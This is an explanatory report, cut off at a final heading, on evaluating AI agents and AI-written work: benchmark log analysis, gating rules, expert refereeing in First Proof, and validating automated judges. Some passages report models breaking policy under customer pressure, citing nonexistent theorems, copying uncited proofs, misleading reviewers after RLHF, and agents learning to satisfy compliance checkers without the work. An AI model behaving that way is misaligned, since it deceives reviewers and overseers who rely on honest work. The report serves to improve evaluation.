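*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. In nine of them, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent could pass five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The airline figures from Procedure-Aware Evaluation come from the same benchmark, so some of these faults probably affect them too.

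The logs also showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two models scored about equally well on the sound tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what a search is for before they start. Someone looking for agents that delete databases can check every flag by hand, so false alarms are acceptable and the search should miss as few cases as possible. Someone studying how a behaviour affects success has to keep both false alarms and misses low. Counting flags separately for passed and failed runs also helps, because shortcuts that appear only in failed runs haven't inflated the score.

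When a rule depends only on a tool call and its parameters, as a refund limit does, an ordinary program should check it. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), an AI judge that read the full transcripts and the grading code still missed 12 of 27 safety violations that fixed rules caught.

### Grading the path or the product

Many developers think evaluators should mostly avoid grading the steps an agent takes. Anthropic's 2026 guidance, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes checks for an exact sequence of tool calls as too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. It generally recommends that evaluators "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks.

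The objection to fixed paths is sound, but grading against a fixed end state can also fail a good alternative. In Anthropic's own example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

The τ-bench runs include a similar case. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the rules didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new flight for $186. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never had a chance to book the flight. If it had, the benchmark would have failed it for changing the database. Cao and colleagues consider this arguably the best customer service in their data, although GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer against her wishes.

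A stronger version of the objection is that a success should count however the agent achieved it. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave in use, and that an agent that succeeded may fail if the setting changes slightly. This is a good reply when the agent looked up the answer, but a weak one when it found a better method, because that method may still work in the new setting.

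Anthropic and Google disagree less than they seem to, because both check an agent's steps when those steps could harm someone. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and caps the refund at $100. Google wants a judge to assess whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

To tell whether a step matters in itself or is merely usual, an evaluator can imagine that the agent skipped it and everything turned out well. If someone still lost a choice or was exposed to a risk they never accepted, the step matters in itself.

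| Step the agent skipped | What is wrong if the result is right | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the customer's agreement to a price | The customer lost the chance to refuse | Void the success |
| Getting a patient's consent to send records | The patient lost control of private information | Void the success |
| Verifying identity before a refund | A stranger could have taken the money | Void the success |
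| Checking that a cancellation went through | Nothing this time, but tools sometimes fail silently | Lower the score |
| Using a calculator for a short sum | Nothing | Ignore |

Rules that matter regardless of the outcome rarely require a fixed sequence of steps. Vasudevan and colleagues wrote their rules as conditions that must hold before an action. The agent must have the patient's consent before it sends records, but it can ask for consent at any earlier point. They also accept different end states when a case allows more than one.

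### Weighing unequal violations

A gate that voids a success after any violation treats all violations as equally serious, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. An agent that charges $209 without consent gets zero, and so does one that misstates the free baggage allowance. A plain average can be too lenient. If consent is one of 20 equally weighted checks, an agent that ignores it but passes the other 19 still scores 95%.

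AgentPex, a tool from Microsoft Research, shows how trivial rules can distract from important ones. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes how the tool extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the trace against them. In the paper's main example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cancelled two duplicate bookings at the customer's request, and AgentPex scored the run 85 out of 100. It flagged slips of tone, such as telling the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and messages that combined text with a tool call. The only flagged problem that a customer would care about was that the agent never confirmed that the cancellations had gone through.

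The total was 85 because AgentPex caps it at the lowest score in any critical category, and the slips of tone had lowered one category to 85. That category also covers whether the agent got the customer's confirmation. An evaluator should put rules of such different importance in separate categories.

Each added gate also makes it more likely that a checker's mistake will fail a sound run. If six checks each wrongly fail 2% of sound runs, and the mistakes are independent, together they reject about 11% of sound runs. AgentPex extracted 104 rules for the airline agent from just two of its categories. If every rule were a gate with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the mistakes were again independent, about 65% of sound runs would fail.

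A gate should therefore contain only the few rules that matter in themselves, preferably ones that a program can check. The rest can go into a weighted score. *AgentLTL* (2026), which scores runs by the weighted share of rules they satisfy, warns that equal weights make the score brittle. One arithmetic error can cause every later check that uses the result to fail, even if the agent did everything else properly.

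### Norms that nobody wrote down

Checks based on written rules miss the unwritten ones. An experienced travel agent would mention that a cheap connection leaves only 35 minutes to change planes, but the airline's policy may not require it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't cover such norms. The patient advocates behind BABA-Bench wrote down 134 rules of conduct that take judgement to apply, but these don't count towards the grade. A perfect score therefore means only that the agent broke none of the rules the program could check.

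An evaluator can identify some of these norms by asking experts to read runs that passed every check and mark whatever bothers them. If several experts raise the same objection, it can become a written rule. Other objections will still need a person's judgement each time.

### Agents that learn to look compliant

Developers can also use compliance checks in training. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* tests a method that removes successful runs that broke a rule, then trains the model on the rest. This should make agents behave better, but it also rewards any behavior that satisfies the checker.

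Checks that cover only whether a step took place are the easiest to pass without doing the work. In the Gold member case, GPT-5 would have passed a check for looking up the customer's profile, although it then contradicted the profile. Gritta and colleagues warn that even the best judges can miss needless tool calls. A checklist should therefore cover both whether the agent took a step and whether it used the result.

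*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) relies on records that the agent can't alter and hides the scoring rules and checkpoints until the run is over. The agent still has to know the company's policy, but not which parts the evaluator will check. The evaluator can also keep some checks out of training and compare the agent's results on those with its results on the rest.

Changing one fact and running the agent again, which helps test an agent's explanations, can also show whether the agent used what it looked up. The evaluator can run the Gold member conversation twice with the same customer messages, changing only the membership level in the profile from "regular" to "Gold". If the agent writes the same note to its human colleague both times, it did not use the membership level it looked up.

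## Organising expert review

Some faults are noticed only when someone who could have done the work reads it closely, and such people are scarce. *Just Ask the Model* cites an estimate that academic peer review costs $1.5 billion a year in the United States alone. An evaluator who hires experts should decide beforehand whom to ask, how many will read each item, what to hide from them and what to do when they disagree. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has faced all of these choices in public and changed its methods as it went.

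### First Proof's second batch

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first batch of *First Proof*, ten questions from their own research whose proofs they had not published. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system and discuss the results on a message board, but there was no formal review. According to Harvard FAS, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that overstate the results they cite, or make a crucial mistake that is hard to spot in a tedious calculation.

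For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and check the results. The harnesses were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, Momus from Princeton, and one from UCLA. Each of the ten problems had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Nature called the second batch the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

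The problems' authors suggested referees, and the organisers found three for each problem, 30 in all. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June to read 39 solutions (ProofCouncil had nine instead of ten because of a technical fault). The review was double-blind. The solutions were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written which. Two or three referees read each solution. Referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to make their own judgements.

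| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreement is about style |
| Minor revisions | There are a few errors, all easy to correct |
| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but a flaw needs significant work |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable |

The top two grades counted as a pass. Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began, so the editors told them to consider whether the fix itself would need review. A revision was minor if the referee was confident that any mathematician in the field could repair the error without a second check. Other evaluators could well use this test, because it separates work that is nearly finished from work that needs another round of expert time. The editors also ruled that a comprehensible, correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

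ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness to five each, and Momus to one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

### What an answer check would have missed

Four of the problems stated the result and asked only for a proof, so there was no answer to compare. Others had a yes-or-no answer, which told the referees little. Problem 8 asked whether a symmetry of one mathematical structure extends to a larger one. The answer is yes, and three of the four systems argued for it, but none gave an acceptable proof.

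Problem 5 is to determine whether a particular random process can settle into more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT correctly concluded that it cannot, but its proof cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that there may be exceptions on a negligible set. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem using a different approach from the problem's human authors, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

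The referees repeatedly found solutions that worked through routine steps in great detail and rushed past the hardest one, often with a phrase like "standard arguments". In problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and it does not appear in that paper.

Referees also recognised borrowed work. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line. It kept Schwartz's terms and his labels T, B, D and H, but did not cite the paper. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a journal would probably have rejected it at once, but it passed here because the mathematics was right. Referees flagged missing or faulty references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

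### Separate scores and a penalty for wrong answers

A grade of minor revisions could therefore mean either a small mathematical gap or a correct proof with uncredited sources. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately for the third batch, in October 2026. Thirty reviewers again met for two days, this time at Carnegie Mellon.

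*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a correctness scale from −1 to 1, on which 0.5 or more counted as correct and submitting nothing scored 0. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering raises a system's expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the second batch, a wrong proof and no submission had both counted as failing to pass, so a system lost nothing by submitting a proof it had reason to doubt.

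| System | Main model | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 10 | 0 |

Siege was the only system that withheld any answers, yet 60% of those it submitted were correct, compared with 70% for Astra, which answered everything.

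The separate scores exposed weaknesses that a correctness score would hide. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so at least three of its seven correct proofs lacked them. Seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions had adequate citations, but about a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

ProofCouncil rose from six passes to nine between the batches. First Proof reports a gain of two, apparently because it credits ProofCouncil with the second-batch problem it lost to the technical fault. The problems and the scoring also changed, so the rise is only a rough measure of progress.

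Scores from other graders are even harder to compare. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its own system passed all ten second-batch problems in September, but the grading compared the system's conclusions with the published answers. No referee read the proofs, and one of the ten passes was for a partial result. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *From Solvers to Research* that evaluations of research mathematics include the review history and any human interventions, which would show such differences.

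### What the refereeing cost

First Proof has published what its systems cost to run, but the time spent on refereeing has to be estimated. Thirty people working for two days is 60 expert-days, or about 1.5 per solution in the second batch and 1.3 in the third, which had 45 solutions. These estimates leave out the editors' time and any work the referees did outside the meetings. The second batch produced about 100 reviews, so each took a little under five hours if the referees worked eight-hour days. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* notes that refereeing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, though most of that is waiting.

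Reviewing one third-batch solution costs about $1,070 at $100 an hour, the rate in the investor's memo example. Astra's ten solutions cost $36 to produce, or $3.60 each, so checking one costs about 300 times as much as producing it.

This changes which system is the better buy. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, more than 50 times as much as Astra.

| | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Running the system | $1,888 | $36 |
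| Estimated refereeing of ten solutions | $10,667 | $10,667 |
| Correct proofs | 9 | 7 |
| Running cost per correct proof | $210 | $5 |
| Total cost per correct proof | $1,395 | $1,529 |

When referees' pay is included, ProofCouncil costs about 9% less per correct proof. By the same estimate, Siege saved about $5,300 in refereeing costs by withholding five solutions.

Spending more on computing doesn't always help. In the second batch, ChatGPT cost $117, Momus about $1,014, ProofCouncil $3,186 and the UCLA harness $4,799. Of ProofCouncil's total, $951 went on problem 4, and the editors rejected the result. Humanize cost about $2,000 in the third batch and solved none of the problems.

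### Choosing experts and deciding what to hide

An expert reviewer is someone who could have done the particular piece of work under review, not just someone with a general qualification. One referee wrote that only a limited number of experts would understand ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10, and that one of them would need between two days and a week to repair it. Problem authors usually know who those experts are, so First Proof's way of finding referees was sensible.

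In a small field, though, the best-qualified reviewer often has a personal interest. One referee on problem 2 found it "pretty shocking" that a solution had cited older papers but not the referee's own. The referee was best placed to notice the omission but also had a personal reason to mind it. An evaluator can deal with this by pairing such a reviewer with one who has no stake in the work.

Reviewers also judge work by its author. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same finance paper but varied which author, if any, they named. Of the reviewers who saw only the Nobel laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known co-author's. Blinding prevents this kind of favouritism, but it doesn't make reviewers better at finding flaws. Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested this in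 1998 by planting eight weaknesses in a medical paper. The 221 reviewers who responded found an average of two, whether or not they knew who had written it.

First Proof's referees didn't know which system had written each solution, but they knew that all of the solutions came from AI. The blinding could therefore stop a referee from favouring OpenAI, but not from being harsher on AI in general. Mixing in human work would have helped, and the organisers already had a human proof of every problem. METR did this with code, and the maintainers who reviewed it accepted only 68% of the human changes. For this to work in mathematics, an editor would first have to put all the proofs into one format. For example, none of the AI solutions to problems 2 and 7 included a diagram, which mathematicians in those fields would expect.

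### Rubric or overall judgement

A rubric works well when somebody can list the requirements beforehand, as physicians do when they write criteria for medical answers. It is riskier for research. On problem 5, the referees admired ProofCouncil's method, but it would have lost marks under a rubric based on the human proof, which used a different one. On problem 9, three systems passed with three different formulas, none of which matched the human one.

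But an overall grade can hide the reviewer's reasons for it. As a compromise, reviewers for the third batch gave a few separate scores, using their own judgement for each. The investor could likewise ask analysts to score a memo separately for accuracy, coverage and clarity, and to give a written reason for any low score. Bad writing in a memo would then be less likely to lower its accuracy score.

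### Comparing agents with professionals

Expert reviewers can also compare an agent's work with a person's. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own fields, along with finished work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human work with an AI's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons in 2025, and OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

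The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

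Comparisons like these are easier for reviewers than grading on an absolute scale, and the human work makes the score easy to interpret. But the standard is only as good as that work. If an analyst's memo and an agent's memo both leave out the same lawsuit, the agent can earn a tie with a memo that the investor shouldn't use. First Proof's referees judged each proof against what a correct proof requires, so a weak human solution couldn't have lowered the standard.

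### How reviewers fail

Even well-qualified reviewers defer to AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 46%. Reviewers who will see an AI's verdict should therefore write down their own before seeing it.

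Confident, well-organised prose can mislead reviewers too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training models on human approval made their answers more convincing but no more accurate. After this training, people working under time limits were more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. First Proof's referees had hours instead of minutes, which probably helped. Reviewers can also guard against being swayed by polished prose by finding the hardest step and reading it first.

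Attention fades quickly. In experiments Mackworth published in 1948, people watching a pointer for occasional double jumps missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. Checking a proof is more absorbing than watching a pointer, but an evaluator should still limit how much each person reads in a day and shuffle the order so that one agent's work doesn't always come last.

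Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for a target object in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. As agents improve, reviewers will see fewer errors, so they may miss a larger share of those that remain.

### How many reviewers to use

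Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of flaws and misses 40%. If three reviewers miss flaws independently, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they catch about 94%.

Reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which lowers this figure. Suppose 20% of flaws are of a kind that nobody in the field thinks to check for, and each reviewer catches 75% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but adding more reviewers soon stops helping.

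| Reviewers | Caught if misses are independent | Caught with a 20% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 79% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |

When reviewers from the same field share a blind spot, adding a third from that field gains only about four points. A reviewer with a different background may add more. For the investor's memo, that reviewer could be a lawyer instead of another analyst.

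These figures also assume that the work fails if any one reviewer finds the flaw. Under a majority vote, at least two of the three must notice it, and the share caught in the independent case falls to 65%, barely better than one reviewer. But if any objection is enough to fail the work, false alarms add up as they do with extra gates. Three independent reviewers who each wrongly object to 10% of sound work would together reject 27% of it. The evaluator should therefore collect every objection and have somebody check whether it is correct.

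### Settling and measuring disagreement

First Proof's editors read the referees' reports and chose the grades themselves instead of counting votes. On one solution to problem 8, two referees recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection, and the editors rejected it. On problem 3, reviewers constructed an explicit counterexample to a lemma in the UCLA harness's solution, and a valid counterexample is decisive even if only one reviewer finds it.

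Other disagreements come from unclear standards, and more evidence about the work won't settle them. First Proof's test for minor revisions resolved some such disagreements. When experts differ only in taste, as they may about how much detail a memo needs, an evaluator can report the range of scores.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of whether reviewers share a standard, because two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

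kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the table below, two reviewers read the same 100 memos and agree on 90 of them.

| | Most memos pass | Half the memos pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers pass | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second passes | 5 | 5 |
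| Both reviewers fail | 5 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the left-hand column, each reviewer passes 90% of the memos, so they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Chance agreement would be even higher at the Remote Labor Index's original success rate of 2.5%, where two reviewers who passed projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. At a success rate of 41.3%, they would agree only about 52% of the time.

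First Proof's referees nearly always agreed about whether a solution should pass. The recommendations listed in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* imply that they split in only one of the 39 cases, for a kappa of about 0.97. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) found an average kappa of 0.17 in a meta-analysis of journal peer review. Journal reviewers also judge how important and interesting a paper is, which leaves more room for disagreement, while First Proof's referees were asked mainly about correctness. They also worked in the same building and could talk, so their judgements weren't fully independent. Their agreement doesn't prove that they were right, since reviewers with the same blind spot will agree about a flawed proof.

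### Planting known errors

To find out how much reviewers miss, an evaluator can plant *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes added to otherwise sound work. Godlee and colleagues' eight weaknesses were seeded errors. For the investor's memos, the procedure could be:

1. Have an expert check a set of memos thoroughly and correct them.
2. Plant realistic mistakes in some copies, such as last year's margin or a missing lawsuit, and leave other copies clean.
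3. Mix both into the reviewers' normal work. Tell them that some memos contain planted errors, but not which.
4. Count the planted errors they find and the objections they raise to clean memos.
5. Remove the test memos before anybody can act on them.

The planted mistakes should resemble mistakes agents make. Reviewers may catch every misspelt company name and still miss an unsupported forecast, so the evaluator should report the catch rate for each kind of error.

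A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors they find. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The estimate can still help show how many real flaws the reviewer misses. If they find 30 real flaws at a catch rate of 60%, there were probably about 50, and about 20 remain. This works only if the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones.

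Seeded errors can also reveal shared blind spots. Suppose three reviewers read the same memos, which contain 50 seeded errors, and each reviewer catches 60% of them. If their misses are independent, all three should miss about three of the errors. If they share a blind spot covering 20% of the errors, all three should miss about 11. The evaluator can use the errors that everybody missed to decide what kind of expert to add.

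Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they no longer expect every memo to be sound. But reviewers who expect mistakes may start to see them where there are none, so clean memos are as important to the test as flawed ones.

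## Using automated judges and choosing what to sample

A busy agent produces more work than any team of experts can read. An automated judge, which is an AI model that scores another model's work, can read all of it, often for less than a dollar an item. The evaluator has to find out how many errors the judge misses and how often it marks sound work as faulty, and decide which items a person should still read.

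### How a judge works

The simplest judge receives the task, the agent's final answer, and a rubric or reference answer, and returns a verdict with a reason. This is enough to check a growth figure, where the judge only has to recognise that 0.12 and 12% are equal. In a ten-page memo, the judge can spot two pages that contradict each other, but without the annual report it can't tell that a profit margin comes from the wrong year.

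A judge that reads the trace can compare the agent's claims with what the tools returned, as GPT-5 did for Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It can also score each action. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) converts such scores into a rule for predicting whether a run will succeed, with a limit on false alarms. The agent's own explanations can mislead a judge that reads them. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic review in which the judge flagged far fewer actions when it could also read the agent's reasoning.

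A judge with tools can open files, run code and fetch sources. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's code reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run programs. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than a reviewer that saw only the proposed change. NIST, the US standards institute, is building judges that check an agent's claims against trusted documents and record which passage supports each claim.

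A judge may not use the tools it is given. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 55% of the mathematical errors without tools and 71% with them. But it never opened a cited paper, although it could have, and found only 27% of the citation errors. The researchers' own system, which has to fetch the cited papers, found 47%. On the machine-learning papers, fetching gave no advantage, possibly because the models had already learned that literature in training.

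### Validating a judge

To validate a judge, experts label a random sample of the agent's work without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator then calculates the judge's catch rate and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound items that it flags. As with human reviewers, raw agreement is a poor guide, because a judge that passes every memo still matches the experts' labels on all the sound ones.

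*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, after first testing it on 164 pairs with known answers. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (97%).

Validation results apply only to the exact combination of model, instructions and tools that the evaluator tested. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request to referee the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found 60% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With longer instructions, Gemini found 37%. A new prompt can therefore change a judge's performance as much as a new model can, so the evaluator should repeat the validation after either change.

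A random sample may contain too few unsound items to measure the catch rate well. If 10% of memos are unsound, 200 expert checks will find only about 20 unsound ones. Planting errors in memos provides more unsound examples without more searching.

### The CRED benchmark

Between January and April 2026, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Paying experts to review them all would have cost too much, so nobody knew how good they were. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested whether AI could review them instead.

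They wrote a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists the kinds of error such a paper can contain. They then tested AI verifiers on papers with planted errors and measured the catch rate, also called *recall*.

| Period | Best recall | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 30% | More than two in three |
| February 2026 | About 83% | One in six |
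| July 2026 | 99% | One in a hundred |

Prices fell just as quickly. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year, and the lowest cost of finding a fifth of them fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. Combinations built largely from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were especially good value.

Codex 5.6 Sol achieved the 99% on papers that each contained one planted error, and recall dropped when papers contained more. The verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding which papers no longer needed a human reader.

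Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured *precision*, the share of a verifier's flags that point to real errors, in a separate test with an expert adjudicator. They used Codex 5.5 because it had the best recall at the time. The precision result therefore doesn't show how many false alarms come with the 99% recall. This matters because a verifier that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall.

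Other tests from this year found lower recall. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best system caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6% recall across eight fields. Both results came from GPT-5.5, an older model than Codex 5.6 Sol, and Litvak planted ten errors in each paper. These differences in models and test design could explain much of the gap, but they also show that we can learn little from one recall figure about a different kind of work.

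### Planted errors and natural ones

A high catch rate on planted errors is useful only if the judge also catches the errors that agents make. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that the models quickly caught nearly all of them. To make the test harder, Litvak started deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. All the systems then missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some measures might be unreported.

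The same problem affects other kinds of checking. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates AI checks on US food-aid cases, assumes that AI can spot contradictions in a case file but generally can't detect income or other facts that nobody reported.

Papers with natural errors also tend to have more than one. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%), most of them minor. If policy papers are similar, CRED's test, with one error per paper, is easier than real checking.

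Bianchi and colleagues could not measure recall on the natural errors, because nobody had a complete list of them. The same checker found 60% of the 90 errors they planted. CRED tests only the kinds of error in its codebook, so a verifier's score doesn't drop when it misses other kinds.

To check whether a judge catches real errors as often as planted ones, an evaluator can collect errors that experts found in the agent's earlier work, restore the uncorrected versions, and run the judge on them. If the judge catches 95% of planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, 60% is the better estimate of how well it will do on new work. Even that may be too high, because errors that experts have already found are probably easier to find than the rest.

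### Whether checking stays expensive

CRED is strong evidence that checking doesn't have to depend on human time and so doesn't have to stay expensive. Searching a policy paper for known kinds of error used to take an expert, but software now does much of it at a rapidly falling price. This goes further than Lean proofs did, because an economics paper has no formal proof for a computer to check.

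But someone still has to decide which flags are right, and checking false alarms can use up the savings. In Litvak's test, one version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 planted errors for about 30 cents a paper, but it made 704 comments on ten papers. If an expert charging $100 an hour needs ten minutes per comment, checking the 70 or so comments on each paper takes nearly 12 hours and costs about $1,170. Many of those comments may be correct, since the original papers had faults of their own, but Litvak did not measure how many.

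Checking five flags in the investor's memo at ten minutes each would cost about $83, compared with $300 for a full review. Checking eighteen would cost as much as the review. The judge therefore lowers the cost to check in the earlier formula only if it raises few enough flags and each one is quick to settle.

OpenAI designed its code reviewer with this in mind and accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues weigh each comment by its expected value:

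value = chance it is right × saving − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves $100, checking a comment costs $20, and a false alarm wastes another $10. Checking a comment with an 80% chance of being right gains $58 on average, while checking one with a 20% chance loses $8. When a missed bug could cost thousands, even the less likely one is worth checking.

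### Errors that judges share

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges always err together. The researchers then estimated how many independent judges would give as much information:

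effective number = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Ten judges built from five small models had an average correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206)). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. They were right about 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

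Adding weaker models increases independence, but it can also add mistakes. A mixed group of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for making decisions tended to go wrong on the same items.

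Several judges are more useful for finding errors than for voting on them. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 errors, while all of them together caught 93. Some errors still escaped every system, though the chance of any error doing so would have been less than 2% if the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently. When several models flag nothing, that is therefore weaker evidence of sound work than it seems.

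The judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent. OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer use the same underlying model. Programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by AI. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But when they gave it less compute, its recall fell faster on AI-written code, which could mean that the model is worse at detecting the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

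### Preference for a familiar style

Judges may also favour work that resembles their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which models preferred answers from their own model family, even when scoring against a rubric. This bias is hard to measure because the preferred answers may actually be better.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests a fairer test, which compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers wrong answers from an equally capable model. The investor could apply this to memos that experts have rejected. If a judge passes 30% of the unsound memos from its own model family and 20% of equally bad ones from another, the ten-point difference is evidence of favouritism. Choosing a judge from a different company reduces this risk, but Hossain and colleagues' results show that it doesn't make the errors independent.

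### Who checks the judge

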